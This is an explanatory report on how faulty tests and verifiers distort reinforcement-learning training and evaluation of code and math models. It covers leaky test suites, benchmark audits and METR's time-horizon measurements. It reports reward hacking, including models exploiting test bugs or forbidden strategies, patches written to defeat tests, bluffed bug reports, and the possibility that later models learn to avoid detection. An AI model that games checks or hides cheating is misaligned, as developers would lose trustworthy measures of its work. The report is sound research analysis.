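The compute curves for mathematics forecast how far the error rate will fall with more training, and a small mistake in their constants usually changes the forecast by a few points. Near the payoff threshold, however, a small change can reverse the result. On the depth-2 puzzles, increasing r by about 19%, from 0.621 to 0.737, raised final honesty from 0% to between 68% and 85%. Very close to the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, honesty survived in only one of two otherwise identical runs.

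A developer can calculate the threshold from samples taken before RL, whereas a compute curve requires data from the first part of a long run. But the threshold predicts only which side a run will end on, not the final error rate. Below the threshold, more training doesn't help once bug reports have disappeared.

The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group's average reward but, unlike the original GRPO, did not then divide by the standard deviation. As with small refusal rewards, this division can turn a tiny difference in reward into a strong push, here towards valid bug reports that earn only slightly more reward than a bluff. The researchers calculate that dividing would lower the depth-2 model's threshold from about 1 to 0.77, but they did not train a model to check.

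The models in the study had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps at a time, on puzzles, short functions and school mathematics. Nobody has tested the threshold on a large coding agent whose reward comes from a real test suite. Such an agent would earn reward for calling buggy code correct only where the tests miss the bug, and its p would probably vary much more from task to task.

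Even for a small model, a developer needs a margin for errors in measuring p. If the coder's true p were 0.66 instead of 0.735, multiplying it by a payoff ratio of 1.5 would give 0.99 instead of 1.10, and the rule would predict collapse.

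## Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Bottman and Oblomkov point out that when tests miss bugs, they can reward a model for calling faulty code correct. They can also reward a model for writing faulty code. A faulty program that passes every test is a false positive, and a correct program that the tests reject is a false negative. Both make the error rate that developers measure differ from the true one.

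### When only the measured error falls

Suppose 70% of a model's programs are right, and the tests reject 5% of those. At first the tests also accept 10% of the wrong programs. Then training teaches the model to write wrong programs that pass more often, until half of them do:

| Share of all programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Wrong and accepted | 3.0% | 15.0% |
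| Measured error rate | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| True error rate | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The measured error rate falls by 12 points, although the model writes no more correct programs than before. If e is the true error rate, a the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and f the share of right programs that they reject, then

measured error = f + (1 − a − f) × e.

With the original values, each point of real improvement lowers the measured rate by 0.85 points. A developer who assumed a and f had stayed the same would interpret the 12-point drop as a real improvement of about 14 points. By the same formula, a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 5%, so the tests can cause part of the floor on a training curve.

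### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

The factor 1 − a − f also measures how well the reward separates right programs from wrong ones. A right program receives an average reward of 1 − f and a wrong one receives a, so the difference is 0.85 at first and 0.45 later. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory in which training drives out wrong answers when this difference is positive, teaches the model nothing when it is zero, and makes wrong answers more common when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

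However, if the model finds a kind of wrong program that always passes, programs of that kind earn a reward of 1 every time, slightly more than the 0.95 that correct programs earn on average. The reward then doesn't favor the correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test with rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

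Mistakes a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used verifiers with deliberate faults. One verifier accepted numbers that were only close to the right answer. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so almost every rollout earned a reward and training stalled. Another verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python", and Gupta and Joshi report that pass@1 ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it brought too little reward for the model to adopt it.

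Programs that compare a final math answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. On MATH-500, one such program had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Tests for short programs tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong code. Measured error rates are therefore more likely to be too high in mathematics and too low in simple programming.

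### Training on weak tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the mistakes in an existing test suite instead of adding artificial ones. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP programming problems. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and used extra tests to score every model on 292 held-out problems.

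After 400 steps, the models trained on weak tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward, but the models trained on the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points in the held-out results, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss below 1.5 points as harmless, which was generous because training improved the models by less than 3 points on held-out MBPP problems. The interval includes a loss of 0.7 points, which would be about a quarter of that gain.

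The weak tests made the measured error rate too low from the start, but the gap hardly grew. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, though elsewhere the paper gives 8.8% for what appears to be the same quantity. A constant gap shifts a training curve without changing its shape, so a forecast of further improvement could still hold even though the measured error rate was too low.

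Training could have made false positives more common, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false positive. In those groups, training reinforced only programs that failed the stricter tests. Yet Zhang found no increase, even in 800-step runs with two other small models. The evidence for one of those models is weak, because the experiment would probably have missed a four-point rise.

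Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 problems where particular mistakes kept earning reward. On nine of them, the same wrong outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. This suggests that training with weak tests preserved mistakes the models already made rather than introducing new ones. The study does not cover larger models, which might be better at finding weaknesses in the tests.

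Stronger tests made the measurement more accurate but did little to improve the model, and they had faults of their own. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts by the main model that had failed the extra tests and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. The others failed because of a faulty extra test, an invalid input, an unstated convention or a time limit. Counting all 2,821 as bugs would have roughly doubled the bug count.

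Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the model before training it and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted where training would reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer can therefore use this inexpensive check to find the worst tests before training.

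Another option is to have a strong model read the code. Given one of the small model's false positives and one of its correct programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked them correctly 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On programs it had written itself, the figure was only 62%. A second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did no better on DeepSeek's programs, which suggests that the mistakes of stronger models are harder to spot regardless of which model reads them. But the two sets of programs differ in other ways, and the comparison covers only two judges.

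### Wrong patches in real repositories

Repository tests have the same weakness. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches (proposed code changes) that would pass a task's tests without fixing the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix to see whether they behaved differently.

When trying to defeat the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8%. Some of the differences in the patches' behavior may be harmless, since Sonnet 5.5 produced a patch that differed on an input described in the problem for only 21.8% of the tasks. These rates measure how often a model can defeat the tests when it tries, not how often an ordinary agent does so.

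Rajan therefore also examined patches that agents had submitted in the normal course of work and that had passed their tests. Language models reviewed the patches and judged some of them to be wrong fixes:

| Source of the passing patches | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (training data) | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym (training data) | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces (training data) | 384 | 2.3% |
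| Terminal-Bench 2 (leaderboard) | 142 | 2.8% |
| DeepSWE (leaderboard) | 1,344 | 0.9% |

No person labelled the SWE-smith patches, and a second model's stricter review would raise their error rate to as much as 10.5%. A separate audit that Rajan cites used a broader definition of an error. Researchers wrote new tests for requirements that a patch might violate, and 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks failed the new tests.

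If 6.9% of accepted patches were wrong, a measured error rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 44%, ignoring false negatives. This modest correction would not distort a trend as long as the share of wrong patches stayed constant. But models also train on the wrong patches. He et al. drew the training tasks for Agent Lightning from SWE-smith, and their safeguards against copied solutions could not make its tests stricter.

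Automatically repaired tests need checking too. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests, the reference fix failed 61.9% of them, so those tests would have penalized correct work. Rajan filtered out such tests by running each new one on both the reference fix and the wrong fix, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Rajan did not train a model on the repaired tasks, but cites another project, Arctic-SWE, that reports better training results after strengthening repository tests. Zhang's finding that stronger tests improved skill only a little may therefore not extend to larger models and longer tasks.

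### Benchmarks with faulty tests

The tests that developers use to compare models accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. These false negatives make models look worse than they are, which is the opposite effect of the false positives that Rajan found.

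The false negatives matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Du and colleagues trained a model to repair repositories, and its best score was 70.4%, which leaves 148 failures. In the worst case, the faulty problems could account for more than half of these. If scores on this benchmark level off, the cause may therefore be the tests rather than the training method.

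OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The maintainers of its second version repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks, which took 404 engineer-hours. Even after this work, Rajan's attacks got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Repairing a benchmark also changes every model's score without any training, so developers cannot put results from the old and new versions on one curve.

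### Cheating and METR's time horizon

Apart from the deliberate attacks, most of the wrong programs so far look like ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, is a more active form of the problem and can be hard to forecast. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments where a model could interfere with the program that scored it, and only two of eight runs with RL alone ended in hacking. Their review also cites a test of 13 leading models on agent tasks, where the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

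METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that cheating made its main measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon, almost unusable. To measure a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The time horizon therefore measures human working time, not how long the model can run (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

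METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
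|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much partly because there are few long tasks. According to *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* in The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Excluding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

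METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. This method makes the most sense for someone who wants the work done, because a model that gets around a task has not completed it. But the method may underestimate the model's capability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors.

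The evaluation does not show that RL caused the cheating. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often it happens. OpenAI provided the access and had to approve the published text, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

Even a falling rate of detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The rate can also fall because the tests have been repaired. In one project that Rajan cites, researchers strengthened the verifiers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking them dropped from 69.9% to 12.1%. The same model had fewer weaknesses to exploit, so the drop does not mean it had become less inclined to cheat.

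### Repairs that change too much

Code can also be poor even when the model passes the tests without gaming them. Someone has to review every line that a model changes, and an unnecessary change can break behaviour that no test covers. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan and colleagues measured whether training on test results increases or reduces unnecessary changes. They trained three Qwen models to repair short programs, each with a one-line bug, and compared an ordinary pass-or-fail reward with one that also scored the edit.

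To score an edit, they start from the reference repair and replace its fix for a bug with the model's version. If the program still passes the tests, the model gets credit for that bug. Recall is the share of bugs repaired, and precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean. The reward is

2/3 × tests passed + 1/3 × F1,

where "tests passed" is 1 or 0. Suppose a model passes the tests after editing four lines, of which two were necessary. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67 and the reward is 0.89. A repair that changed only the two necessary lines would earn 1. (In training, the two parts are normalized separately before they are combined.)

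The table gives error rates, so lower is better in every column. The last two columns come from the test on programs that were already correct:

| Model and training | Failed repairs | Edited lines not needed | Correct programs changed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before RL | 63.5% | 64.2% | 69.4% | 19.3% |
| 4 billion, tests only | 44.9% | 70.0% | 80.7% | 17.8% |
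| 4 billion, PreciseCoder | 44.7% | 35.1% | 52.0% | 13.5% |
| 9 billion, before RL | 58.8% | 56.1% | 63.4% | 18.7% |
| 9 billion, tests only | 36.1% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 11.4% |
| 9 billion, PreciseCoder | 37.5% | 32.3% | 48.4% | 11.8% |
| 27 billion, before RL | 27.1% | 50.2% | 68.9% | 15.5% |
| 27 billion, tests only | 23.7% | 56.8% | 73.1% | 12.6% |
| 27 billion, PreciseCoder | 20.7% | 20.8% | 54.2% | 11.1% |

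Training on tests alone reduced failed repairs at all three sizes but increased the share of unnecessary edits. The models also altered more of the correct programs but broke fewer of them than before.

Zhan and colleagues also claim that the test reward teaches models to make larger edits, but the evidence is mixed. On the training problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's average edit grew from 3.9 lines to 8.3. On held-out problems, however, the two smaller models edited slightly fewer lines after training, and only the largest edited slightly more.

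The reward for precise edits sharply reduced unnecessary changes at every size and kept the failure rate about the same as with ordinary training or lower. It worked without any correct programs in the training data. Unlike Zhang's stronger tests, which checked correctness more thoroughly, this reward measures unnecessary changes, which the tests had ignored. It requires a reference repair for every training problem, which is easy to obtain when researchers insert the bugs themselves but much harder for open-ended work.

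Some of the benefit carried over to real repositories. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter model's error rate was 74.1% before RL, 71.9% after RL on test results alone and 67.3% after RL with the new reward. Zhan and colleagues also gave the largest model repositories in which the problem was already fixed. It broke 11.0% of them before RL, 13.1% after RL on test results alone and 8.9% after RL with the new reward. If each figure covers all 500 problems, the increase from 11.0% to 13.1% is about ten repositories and could easily be due to chance.

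### Security, maintenance and fitness to merge

Tests often leave out security too. In the SWE-smith data, Rajan found a wrong fix that left a login service no longer requiring an encrypted connection or checking signatures. A wrong fix in the R2E-Gym data sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site despite a setting meant to prevent that. Both passed their tests, and developers then used them as examples for models to imitate. These cases show how insecure code can earn a reward, but not how often it does or whether this is becoming rarer.

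Zhan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for a project to accept. Even among the agent-written pull requests that were eventually merged, a person had to revise 45%. A benchmark that only runs tests would not record those revisions.

Whether such errors fall more slowly than test failures depends on the comparison. In the PreciseCoder results, unnecessary edits did not fall at all during training when the reward came only from tests. Across released models, they fell nearly as fast as test failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex failed 24% of the debugging tasks in one test, and 60% of the lines it edited were unnecessary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 13.9% and 38.5%, a drop of about 42% in failures and 36% in unnecessary edits. This comparison is rough because the two results may come from different sets of problems and the models differ in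 much more than their RL.

Tasks that require judgement are harder still to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful. Performance on this task was low, but only repeated measurements could show whether it is also improving more slowly.
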